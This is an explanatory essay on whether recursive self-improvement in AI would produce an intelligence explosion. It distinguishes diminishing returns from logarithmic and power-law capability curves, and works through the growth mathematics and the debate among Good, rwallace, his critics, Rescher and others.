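# Diminishing returns and logarithmic capability curves in arguments about recursive self-improvement

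## What "diminishing returns" and "a logarithmic curve" each claim

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems repeatedly do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. The best-known argument that this would lead to rapid escalation comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

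Good left the repetition implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a chain in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at AI research and other intellectual work. Forethought uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, the process has already begun in a small way, though this doesn't establish whether an explosion will follow. AI systems have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and helped to write the code for new AI systems.

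Good's premises leave open how much better each machine would be than the last, and how much work each step would take. Critics of his argument tend to address these questions with one of two claims. Some say that research has diminishing returns, meaning that each round of effort yields less than the one before. Others say that capability follows a logarithmic curve, meaning that each equal step up takes twice the resources of the previous one. On either view, AI that improves AI would not lead to runaway growth in capability.

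Diminishing returns and a logarithmic curve are different claims. They differ in the shape of the curve, and they usually concern different inputs and outputs. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), gives them as separate reasons for doubt, but other writers merge them. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, assumes a logarithmic relation, derives from it that machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, and describes the assumption as the kind of "diminishing returns" familiar from chess.

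### The shapes of the curves

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. A logarithmic curve is the specific case in which each doubling of the input adds the same amount of output. It plots as a straight line when only the input axis is logarithmic. A power law, in which each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor, plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

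The table shows how three curves respond as resources double four times. The square root is a power law with exponent ½. The last column is a saturating curve, which rises towards a ceiling of 1 without reaching it. The columns have no common unit, so only their shapes can be compared.

| Resources (R) | Logarithm, log₂R | Square root, √R | Saturating curve, R/(1+R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
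| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.94 |

The logarithm, the square root and the saturating curve all have diminishing returns, because each added unit of resources adds less output than the one before. On the logarithm, going from 1 unit to 2 adds one point of output. Going from 8 to 16 also adds one point but takes eight units, so each unit adds an eighth of a point on average.

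The curves differ in how much they gain per doubling. The logarithm gains exactly 1 every time. The square root gains 0.41, then 0.59, 0.83 and 1.17, so each doubling adds more than the last. The saturating curve gains 0.17, then 0.13, 0.09 and 0.05, and further doublings soon add almost nothing.

Diminishing returns requires only that the slope of the curve falls as R rises. A logarithmic curve requires the slope to fall in proportion to 1/R. Each doubling of R then produces the same gain, because it covers twice as many units as the previous doubling at half the gain per unit. Successive doublings produce larger gains if the slope falls more slowly than 1/R, as it does for the square root, and smaller gains if it falls faster. A logarithmic curve therefore implies diminishing returns, but returns can diminish without following a logarithmic curve, so refuting the logarithmic claim does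 not refute diminishing returns.

The difference is easy to miss over a short range. The logarithm and the square root in the table are equal at R = 4 and R = 16 and stay close between those points, so a researcher with noisy measurements over that fourfold range could hardly tell them apart. At a million units, the logarithm has reached about 20 and the square root 1,000, while the saturating curve is still just under 1. This matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion because they nearly always concern the long range.

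### Where in the loop each claim applies

When an AI system improves its successors, the process is a loop with three links. Resources, chiefly computing power, produce capability. Capability produces research at some rate. Research then produces new resources or a more efficient use of existing ones.

Forethought lists several ways the loop could close, which feed back into it at different points. An AI system might devise better tools for making chips, or better chip designs for existing factories; either would add resources. It might get more out of the same computing power by making pretraining more efficient, pretraining being the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Or it might raise its capability without new hardware by adjusting its own weights, the numbers that training sets, or by rewriting its harness, the software around the model that lets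 it use tools and carry out tasks.

The phrase "logarithmic curve" normally describes how capability depends on resources. The 2010 argument about a "curve of capability" concerns this relationship, and holds that every doubling of resources produces the same gain. One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt concerns it too. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. These results relate hardware to task performance and don't measure research effort.

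According to the same summary, the number of transistors on the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, or about 25 doublings. Intelligence would have grown about 33-million-fold if it were proportional to the number of transistors, but would have risen by about 25 equal steps if it followed a logarithmic curve. The institute draws a more cautious conclusion, that intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware. All three curves in the table fit that description, so the institute is claiming only diminishing returns, even though the evidence from the five tasks points to a logarithmic curve in particular.

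A logarithmic curve is different from logarithmic growth. When Thorstad contrasts logarithmic, linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, he is describing intelligence over time. A logarithmic curve, as defined above, relates capability to resources, so capability over time depends on how fast the resources arrive. If hardware doubles every two years, a system on a logarithmic curve gains the same amount of capability every two years, which is linear growth. Its capability grows logarithmically in time only if hardware arrives in equal annual amounts. If resources grow faster than exponentially, capability growth accelerates, although the system is still on a logarithmic curve.

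"Diminishing returns", by contrast, usually describes the link between research and its results. The input is researchers, or money spent on them, and the output is improvements in a technology. Two effects can make the returns fall. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The easier discoveries also come early, so each later improvement takes more effort. Economists call the first effect stepping on toes and the second fishing out. Models of self-improving AI use the returns ratio, which compares the two effects, to predict whether an explosion will occur. Neither effect requires each doubling of input to add the same amount of output, as a logarithmic curve does. Ideas could get harder to find along a square-root curve, a logarithmic curve or some other curve that flattens.

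The middle link, from capability to the rate of research, matters a good deal, though neither phrase normally describes it. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one point of capability, as a logarithmic curve requires, and that each extra point doubles the speed of research. Then the speed of research grows in proportion to computing power. If each point instead adds a fixed amount to the speed of research, that speed grows only logarithmically with computing power. A well-measured curve from computing power to capability therefore settles little by itself, because one also has to know how much each point of capability speeds up research.

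The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones use a fishing analogy to separate this middle link from the last one. Innovation may get harder partly because of the fisherman's limits. Human researchers can master only so much existing knowledge, and the burden grows as knowledge accumulates. An AI system that can take in much more might escape that burden. But if good ideas are scarce because people have already caught the easy ones, a better fisherman still faces the same pond. Higher capability can speed up research without making the remaining problems easier.

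The blog post from Princeton CITP blurs the distinction between the links. Its comparison with chess concerns what extra computing power achieves, which is the first link. But its equation covers the whole loop, from capability back to capability, because it makes the rate at which intelligence rises proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. One could defend this step, since machine design may well resemble chess in this respect, and the post presents the resemblance as plausible, not known. Still, the step requires a further assumption about research that the chess curve does not establish.

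### What counts as an explosion

Whether either claim defeats Good's conclusion depends also on what "explosion" means, and writers use the word in at least three ways.

In its loosest usage, "explosion" means only that growth is fast. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition does not specify the shape of the growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar idea, measuring an explosion by how many years of AI progress fit into one year or less. Once AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, its model gives about a 60% chance of fitting in three or more years of progress and about a 20% chance of ten or more.

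Growth can be fast in this sense without accelerating after the initial jump. If capability would have followed some path A(t) with human researchers, and follows A(10t) with automation, then each calendar year brings ten years of progress. Forethought uses this case to warn that a change of speed alone could be dangerous. The warning holds even if A(t) is a straight line, as it would be on a logarithmic curve with exponentially growing hardware.

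Many authors mean something stronger, and Thorstad explains why by distinguishing absolute from relative growth. Absolute growth is the number of units gained per year, and relative growth is the percentage gained. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage rate stays constant, and it can be slow. If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years.

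In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, for instance from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after. Singular growth goes further and would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held forever. Thorstad's example of singular growth is a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

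Economists have their own labels for the last two. In a "Type I" growth explosion, as Aghion and colleagues define it, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment. A "Type II" explosion produces infinite output in finite time. They add that people who predict a date for "the singularity" differ on which of the two the date refers to. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopt both labels and add a milder possibility, a permanent rise in the growth rate. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which took global growth from near zero to something over 2% a year. By the standards of earlier centuries, that was an explosion of the fast kind, but it was neither Type I nor Type II.

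A single equation generates most of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that improves itself, k is a constant, and p is the feedback exponent, which expresses how strongly the current level of A affects how fast A rises. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, set out several such models on a mailing list so that people could state which one they had in mind. In one, an engineer works on a system at a steady pace and capability rises in a straight line, so p = 0. In another, the system improves itself at a speed proportional to its own capability, so p = 1 and growth is exponential. In a third, the speed is inversely proportional to capability, so p = −1. The system keeps improving itself forever, but each doubling takes four times as long as the one before.

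When p is greater than 1, growth becomes infinite in a finite time. With p = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

The equation also gives "diminishing returns" another meaning, which applies to the loop as a whole. Forethought speaks of decreasing returns when doubling A less than doubles the speed at which A rises, which is the case whenever p is below 1. As long as this holds, growth cannot be super-exponential or singular, but it can still accelerate in absolute terms. With p = ½, for example, capability grows as the square of time, so each year adds more than the year before. Diminishing returns on one link do not imply diminishing returns for the whole loop, since a steeper link elsewhere can make up the loss.

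Under this equation, all super-exponential growth is singular, which may be why the two are so easy to confuse. Other equations can produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. In Forethought's example, dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A does. A therefore grows as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date.

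Forethought doubts that anyone working in the field expects the infinity to happen. Authors who use singular models generally assume that something will stop the process first, such as a ceiling on what the available hardware or algorithms can do. They claim that the steep part of the curve may describe a real stretch of AI progress better than an exponential would. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, that stretch could be brief and still cover an enormous range of capability.

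## The argument that every doubling of resources buys the same gain

An AI researcher with the screen name rwallace (2010) made a broad version of the logarithmic claim in *The Curve of Capability*, published on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He or she argued that each doubling of resources tends to bring the same increase in capability, whether the resource is computer memory, programmers' time or brain tissue, and concluded that AI will probably never "foom", the site's slang for a self-improving system suddenly pulling away from everyone else.

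### The examples

He begins with two memory upgrades. In the late 1980s he added half a megabyte to an Amiga 500, and some twenty years later he added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the two felt equally useful. He thinks this is because each one doubled the machine's memory.

His evidence from chess and Go is stronger. Each doubling of computing power, he writes, adds roughly the same number of points to a program's Elo rating, which is based on its results against other players. He expects the chess curve to flatten eventually, since a finite amount of computation would solve the game completely, but the pattern had held over a surprisingly wide range. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) later measured the gains in both games in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold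 increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go the figure was 246, or about 74 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs and 49% among the Go programs.

The rest of his list covers a lot of territory:

- **Chip design.** Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and each generation takes twice the computing power of the last to design in a given time.
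- **Rockets.** From Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rockets to the V2, Sputnik and Apollo, each advance took orders of magnitude more energy, with labour rising to match. Apollo employed half a million people.
- **Programming and writing.** A program written in two days can do significantly more than one written in a day, but nobody would notice the difference between 365 days' work and 366. He sees the same pattern in the steps from an essay to a textbook or from a short story to a novel.
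- **Brains.** Nematode worms have hundreds of neurons, insects have thousands, and vertebrates have millions or billions.

He also considers the atomic bomb, which looks like a counterexample because nuclear explosives hold about a million times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. He responds by comparing deaths. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed over 100,000 people by the estimate he uses, in the same range as Hiroshima, and the first atomic bombs took 130,000 workers and $2 billion to produce. That's a fair point about military effect, but the conclusion depends on the choice of measure, since the bomb still breaks the rule by energy density.

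The argument's main strength is the breadth of its examples. Chess alone could be a special case, but the same pattern in machines, organisms and human labour is harder to dismiss. Most of the examples, though, support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The 366th day of programming adds less than the second, which shows diminishing returns, but a square-root curve would fit that observation as well as a logarithm. The neuron counts come with no measure of how much more capable each animal is. The two games are the only examples with a scale on which anyone has checked that each doubling brings the same gain, and Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, as a commenter pointed out under the post.

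### Why the rule might hold

When another commenter asked for a theoretical basis, rwallace conceded that he had no rigorous model and offered a sketch with two causes.

One is the difficulty of search. For many problems, it is easy to check a solution but very hard to find one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He ties this to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Chess shows how such a search produces a logarithmic curve. In a simplified example from Thompson and colleagues, each player has ten possible moves at every turn, so looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating 1,000,000. Each further move requires ten times as much computing. If playing strength rises steadily with depth of search, it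 will rise with the logarithm of computing power.

The other cause is Amdahl's law, by which the unimproved parts of a task limit the overall gain. rwallace thinks the curve is so robust because a breakthrough on one part of a problem leaves the rest as slow as before.

Commenters questioned rwallace about the role of algorithms. One said that even people who allowed for steadily faster computers had expected RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a factoring challenge, to remain unfactored for hundreds of years, but new algorithms cracked it far sooner. A new algorithm also changed computer Go. rwallace notes that the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. Each doubling of computing power began to improve play only after the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible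 continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

He reads this as Go starting to follow the curve. But that change came from a new idea rather than a doubling of hardware, and a self-improving AI would be looking for such ideas. He defended the rule by arguing that any one breakthrough solves only a small part of some larger problem. A critic replied that one can always invent a larger problem, so this defence can never fail. It protects the rule by changing which problem the rule is about. The search argument also has a gap, since P ≠ NP concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and a system trying to improve itself may never need to solve those.

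### The step from chimpanzee to human

rwallace admits one spectacular exception. Over five or six million years, the human lineage roughly tripled its brain size and changed the brain's organisation by what he guesses was a matter of percentages. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so the rule would predict between one and two ordinary steps up. Instead, our ancestors went from almost no symbolic thought to fully general symbolic thought, and from a small niche to control of the planet.

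His explanation is that the chimpanzee's abilities were uneven. It far outdid the machines of 2010 in perception, movement and social reasoning. Yet even chimpanzees trained in sign language couldn't parse a sentence as well as the text adventure games that ran on a Commodore 64, a cheap home computer of the 1980s. Symbolic thought was the only thing missing from a highly developed system, and adding it unlocked the system's other abilities all at once.

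He gives two reasons why AI is unlikely to repeat the jump. Engineers have not neglected any key area the way evolution neglected symbols, so there is no missing piece that would produce a similar jump once added. And genetic innovations mostly stay within a species, whereas engineers constantly copy one another's inventions, so a group that made such a jump couldn't easily keep it to itself. The copying argument addresses whether one group would get far ahead of the rest, but not how fast the whole field could move. If anything, rapid copying would help everyone speed up.

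Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known defender of the view that self-improvement would lead to a very rapid explosion, replied in the thread that the post ignores feedback, since better intelligence is better at making better intelligence. He also rejected the story about lopsidedness. He argued that chimpanzees were complete animals suited to their environment, and that natural selection added a little complexity and about four times the computing power, which produced an enormous jump. He said nothing in the post supports the claim that only one such jump exists, and suggested that a system's ability to modify its own code might provide another. rwallace replied that programs had been modifying their own code for decades.

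Another commenter countered Yudkowsky's complaint by pointing out that nobody had shown that a second jump exists, either. That's true, but Yudkowsky needs only the possibility of another jump, whereas rwallace claims that one is very unlikely. The diagnosis of lopsidedness also comes entirely from hindsight, since an observer before humans existed would have had little reason to call the chimpanzee unfinished. Asked about gaps in today's abilities, rwallace said that computers already make up for people's weaknesses in memory and arithmetic, and that he saw no large gap in the combination, though he granted that he couldn't prove there was none.

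A rival explanation of the exception would hurt his case more. The commenter Perplexed credited language with making culture possible, so that people pooled what they learned and became collectively far smarter than any individual. On this account, the most dramatic departure from the curve came from a feedback loop in which knowledge helped produce more knowledge.

### The same sum or the same percentage

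Perplexed also wrote in the thread that the curve of capability looked like a rediscovery of the law of diminishing returns, which economists had known for years. He added that the law is really just a rough empirical regularity with many examples behind it, and that economists had since found increasing returns in young industries such as electronics and biotechnology.

rwallace didn't accept the comparison: "I don't think so, I think that's a different thing." He said he would have liked to use increasing returns as an example in his own favour. He remembered reading that every doubling of the number of widgets a factory makes cuts its costs by a certain amount, with remarkable consistency across industries. Another reader recalled a figure of 20%.

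Perplexed noticed that a 20% cut per doubling is a power law, whereas he had taken rwallace to be proposing a logarithmic curve. "The same amount" per doubling can mean the same sum, which gives a logarithmic curve, or the same percentage, which gives a power law. Starting from 100, a gain of 10 per doubling reaches 120 after two doublings, and a gain of 10% reaches 121. After a hundred doublings, the totals are 1,100 and nearly 1.4 million.

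rwallace chose the percentage. The curve of capability, he clarified, is a straight line on a log-log graph, which makes it a power law, and his clearest example was chip design, where repeated doublings of input give repeated doublings of output. What he meant to rule out was faster growth, such as each doubling taking half the time of the one before.

This clarification changes the argument a great deal. If output Y depends on input X through a power law, Y = cX^s, then

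log Y = log c + s log X

and the line on the log-log graph has slope s. Each doubling of the input multiplies the output by 2^s. In rwallace's example the output doubles when the input doubles, so s = 1, and every extra unit of input adds exactly as much as the one before it. Those are constant returns. So he was right that his claim differs from diminishing returns, but it also differs from a logarithmic curve, which isn't straight on a log-log graph at all. For Y = log₂X the slope is about 0.36 at 16 units of input and has fallen to about 0.07 by a million.

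Most of his examples don't fit the clarified version. Each doubling adds the same number of Elo points, and two memory upgrades that feel equally useful also add equal amounts, as far as one can tell. Thompson and colleagues fitted both logarithmic and log-log lines to their data. The log-log slopes were 0.05 for both chess and Go, 0.04 for protein folding, 0.11 for oil exploration and between 0.02 and 0.04 for weather forecasting. At a slope of 0.05, doubling the computing power raises the score by about 3.5%. The exact values depend on each field's scoring scale, so they shouldn't be given much weight, but none implies a gain close to the doubling that rwallace describes for chips.

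### What a straight line rules out

If a system's capability A is the input to its own improvement, and the rate of improvement is a power law in A with slope s, then A follows the equation from the previous section, dA/dt = kA^p, with p = s. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the previous one.

| Slope (s) | Doubling the input multiplies the rate of improvement by | Years taken by the first four doublings, if the first takes one year |
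|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 1, 1.07, 1.15, 1.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

A slope of 1 gives the steady exponential growth that rwallace expects. But every row of the table is a straight line on a log-log graph, including the last, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, his own example of what can't happen. At any slope above 1, growth in the model is singular, meaning that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 15 years even at a slope of 1.1. A straight line is therefore consistent with every growth pattern in the table, and the slope determines which one occurs.

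In another comment he said that he was "merely arguing against the existence of steeper growth than that". Perhaps the most charitable reading is that the slope never exceeds 1. This claim is clear and may be true, but neither of his two causes is a reason to believe it. Exponentially hard search and unimproved parts of a task explain why returns might be poor, but not why they should be exactly good enough to sustain an exponential and never better.

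His account of chip design depends on an equally exact figure. Suppose that each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last and takes twice as much computing to design, and that engineers use the same number of machines each time. The extra speed cancels the extra work, and every generation takes equally long. If the work rose only 1.9 times per generation, each design would take 5% less time than the one before. If the first design took two years, infinitely many generations would fit into 40 years. If the work rose 2.1 times, each design would take 5% longer than the one before, and progress would gradually slow. He gives no source for the factor of two, and a modest error in either direction would change the forecast from steady progress to acceleration or slowdown.

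### Whether chip design already closes the loop

When the commenter saturn objected that rwallace had skipped over recursive self-improvement, rwallace replied that it was already happening in chip design. He argued that each generation of computers does more of the work of designing the next, and that the observed result is steady exponential improvement with no explosion.

saturn replied that a process with several steps can't go faster than its slowest step. Unless Intel's engineers do nothing but press a button marked "make a new CPU design" every few months, the slowest step is still human thought, which hasn't improved. A second critic called this weak self-improvement, because the bottleneck lies outside the part that gets better.

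The evidence in the thread was mixed. A developer of chip-design software reported that his users cared a lot about speed, since the software's running time was a major bottleneck in chip design. Another commenter, wedrifid, doubted that raw computing power was the main constraint. If it were, he argued, a chip maker could keep back, say, 30% of its output to build supercomputers for its own designers and pull steadily ahead of its competitors. A commenter also pointed out that processor clock speeds had stopped rising. If chip design depended on running long calculations one step after another, that plateau should also have slowed growth in the number of transistors per chip, but the commenter saw no sign that it had.

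The long record of steady doubling is direct evidence that p is about 1 if computers do the slow part, because the loop is then already closed. If people do it, the record is little evidence of how a closed loop would behave. The commenter Jordan showed why with a thought experiment about human minds copied into software and running a thousand times faster. If chip speeds kept doubling at the usual rate in the minds' subjective time, the first doubling would take about a day of real time. Each doubling would speed up the minds that had to produce the next, so the whole infinite series would finish in two days.

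Jordan called this result absurd and meant it only as a warning against extrapolating the old curve. Human designers working at a fixed speed had produced dA/dt = kA. If their speed instead rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², even though chips are no easier to design than before. This assumes that designers' thinking time alone determined the rate of past progress. If growing budgets and faster design computers also contributed, p would be lower than 2, and by rwallace's account it would still be 1.

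rwallace had a fallback here. Some bottleneck will always lie outside the part being improved, he said, if only because information ultimately has to come from the physical world. His critics agreed that such a limit exists but thought an AI could far surpass people before reaching it. They were also asking for less than he was denying. saturn said that "foom" had never meant unbounded speed, only progress too fast for humans to keep up with. A steady exponential with a short enough doubling time would count.

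### What each side would count as a refutation

rwallace said what would change his mind. If he was wrong, then wherever people managed to close the loop even partly, they should see sustained improvement faster than an exponential. His candidates were chip design, programming tools and Eurisko, an early AI program that rewrote some of its own rules of thumb. If he was right, steady exponential growth would remain the best that anyone could get. He believed that all the evidence so far pointed his way.

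It fits his view and his critics' view equally well. The critics held that human thought determined the rate of progress in all those cases, so they too would have expected no runaway growth from chip design in 2010.

wedrifid proposed a different test: build an AI of roughly human level and see whether the world as we know it ends within a year. This one does separate the two positions, although it also depends on what such an AI would do with its abilities, and a quiet year wouldn't show that growth had stayed exponential. rwallace complained that he had asked for a prediction and received an apocalypse. He wanted an event that could count against his opponents before it was too late to matter.

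In a separate exchange, wedrifid and rwallace came closest to proposing a test. wedrifid said that chip design would become a relevant example once new chips were inventing new design software. rwallace predicted that believers in an explosion would then simply demand a further level of invention, and wedrifid answered that they would be dead by then, along with everyone else. Neither proposed measuring whether successive doublings get shorter as machines take over more of the slow work, although wedrifid had said earlier that the steepness of the recursion was what mattered.

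## What follows when a logarithmic curve feeds back into itself

If capability follows a logarithmic curve, with each doubling of resources adding one point, the returns to self-improvement still depend on how the extra capability feeds back into resources, which the curve does not specify. Many sceptics conclude that a system working on its own improvement would get only logarithmic returns, some from the history of science and others from a differential equation. Both arguments depend on how that feedback works.

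### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

In 2008 a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays about self-improvement objected that knowledge feeds on itself only while it keeps spreading into new domains. The commenter argued that people who keep working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially more resources to maintain a constant output, and that an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would also get logarithmic returns. The commenter cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in support.

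In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources yields the same number of discoveries. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on how to prioritise research for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that Rescher inferred this from two trends. The number of first-rate discoveries rose linearly over time, while the resources going into science grew exponentially, a pattern that a logarithmic curve produces. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher later credited the idea to the historian Edward Gibbon and named the law after him.

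*Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) describes a possible mechanism. Once scientists exhaust the major findings within reach of one generation of instruments, they need a new generation that is roughly ten times better in precision, energy or some other capacity. Rescher also supposes that natural phenomena are spread evenly across temperatures, pressures and field strengths, with no cluster near the conditions people are used to. If each tenfold improvement leads to about as many discoveries as the one before, total discoveries rise with the logarithm of instrument power.

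The law has some support from data. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the total number of people working in each field. A logarithm fit the data except in the early phases of both fields, where a square root seemed to fit better. Returns also fluctuated a good deal from period to period. When Wagner-Döbler instead counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing, so the law is about work of the highest quality.

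Cotton-Barratt expects such exceptions from his theoretical model, with returns better than logarithmic at the start of a field and worse near its end. It isn't obvious which phase machine learning research is in. A system that could open up new fields would keep returning to the steep early part of the curve, which is roughly the exception the commenter allowed.

Even where the law holds exactly, it determines only how many discoveries a given quantity of resources will produce. Rescher's straight line also required resources to grow at a steady percentage rate. In the history he described, those resources came from the wider economy, and a first-rate discovery did little to change how fast they arrived. The commenter's AI would be different because its discoveries would add to the resources available for the next ones. Whether its progress would still follow a straight line depends on this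 feedback, which Rescher's data don't cover.

### The T log T argument

The post from CITP, which carries an update from January 2018, does include the feedback. Its equation is

dI/dt = k log I

where I is the intelligence of the machine. The logarithm comes from the post's comparison with chess: a machine's skill as a designer is assumed to rise with the logarithm of its intelligence.

Under this equation, intelligence at time T grows like T log T. Once intelligence is large, its logarithm hardly changes, so the system gains nearly the same amount each year. Raising intelligence from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the speed of improvement.

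The square root that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields would give much faster growth than the logarithm. If both curves start at I = 2 with k = 1, then after 10,000 units of time the logarithmic version, using natural logarithms, reaches about 100,000 and the square-root version about 25 million. The percentage growth rate falls in both, so neither is an explosion in the super-exponential sense.

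The CITP post concludes, fairly modestly, that believers in an explosion must explain why machine design would differ from chess. It also rejects Good's word "unquestionably". The mathematics supports that rejection, because a system could obey this equation, and it would then improve itself indefinitely without exploding.

But the equation also assumes, less visibly, that a given level of design skill adds a fixed *number* of units of intelligence each year. According to CITP, computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, while the people designing the computers had much the same brains throughout. If fixed skill added a fixed number of units, computing power should have grown in a straight line rather than by a fixed percentage. Engineers who got better at their jobs might then raise the percentage, which leads to a very different equation.

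A sceptic can reply that the engineers' numbers, budgets and tools all grew, and that this growth may explain why the curve was exponential. That's a reasonable defence, but it relies on evidence about research effort. The chess curve doesn't help us choose between a fixed number and a fixed percentage.

### Three ways to close the loop

Let R be resources, counting both hardware and the efficiency with which software uses it, and let C be capability. A logarithmic curve is

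C = a ln R

where a determines how many points each doubling brings. Differentiating gives

dC/dt = a × (dR/dt)/R

so capability rises at a speed proportional to the *percentage* growth rate of resources. What matters is therefore how C affects that rate.

If each point of capability adds a fixed amount, k, to the yearly gain in resources, and capability is C = a ln R, then dR/dt = kC = ka ln R. This is the CITP equation in different notation. Resources grow barely faster than linearly, and capability grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

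Resources grow much faster if each point of capability adds a fixed amount to their percentage growth rate. One more point might raise yearly growth from 10% to 12%, and another to 14%. Then dR/dt = kCR = kaR ln R, and resources grow as a double exponential. Capability grows exponentially, even though each doubling of resources still adds the same amount of capability.

Forethought suggests one way this could happen. Suppose there are R AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with log R, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Their combined contribution then rises with R log R. Forethought adds that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily upset this result, so it isn't a safe default assumption.

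A third possibility is that each point *multiplies* the yearly gain, so that dR/dt = ke^(bC). Substituting a ln R for C turns the exponential into a power:

dR/dt = kR^(ab)

The logarithm has disappeared, leaving the standard feedback equation with p = ab. Growth is singular when ab is greater than 1.

For example, suppose each doubling of resources adds one point of capability, and each point multiplies the speed of research by 2^m. Each doubling has to add twice as many units as the one before, but research adds them 2^m times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−m) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year and m = 2, the next two take half a year and a quarter of a year. If m = 1, every doubling takes a year. If m = ½, the next two take 1.41 and 2 years.

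Gaining ten points of capability would take just under two years in the first case, ten years in the second and about 75 in the third. All three systems follow the same logarithmic curve, so a plot of capability against resources would not show which one was about to explode.

The commenter's example of faster chips fits the multiplying rule fairly well. Chip makers needed exponentially rising investment to keep performance doubling at a steady rate. The returns look logarithmic only if each doubling counts as one unit of progress, but each doubling also doubles the speed of any research whose pace depends on computing.

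Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about experience curves, the pattern of falling factory costs that rwallace had wanted to use as an example. He assumes that efforts to improve efficiency have logarithmic returns and that the effects of separate breakthroughs multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Under these assumptions, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, and exponential growth in semiconductor production yields Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

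He contrasts this with the approval of new drugs in the United States, which has risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing resources. On his account, the same logarithmic law could explain both records, because drug approvals add up while improvements in chip making multiply. He grants that his conclusion depends partly on each of his assumptions, and there are other explanations for the drug record. But if he's even roughly right, finding logarithmic returns in a field is a poor guide to whether progress there will be linear or exponential.

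The threshold of ab = 1 assumes that research at a given speed adds a fixed number of units to R. If it added a fixed percentage instead, the equation would become dR/dt = kR^(1+ab), and R would become infinite in finite time for any positive value of ab. If each further percentage point took more work than the last, the exponent would be lower. A sceptic therefore has to argue that a and b are low or that research gets harder as it progresses, and the shape of the capability curve establishes neither.

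### Researchers who run on their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduces a method for working out what feedback does to a growth curve. Its example is a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and declares that he is now taking advantage of recursion. The bond raises his total earnings after t years from 100,000t to 100,500t. To get exponential growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the payments.

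Yudkowsky tests whether a loop is strong by imagining that an extra $10,000 drops out of the sky. The windfall makes no lasting difference to the curve for someone who always buys $100 of bonds a year, but it raises the earning power of someone who invests half of any money he finds, and the extra earnings raise it again.

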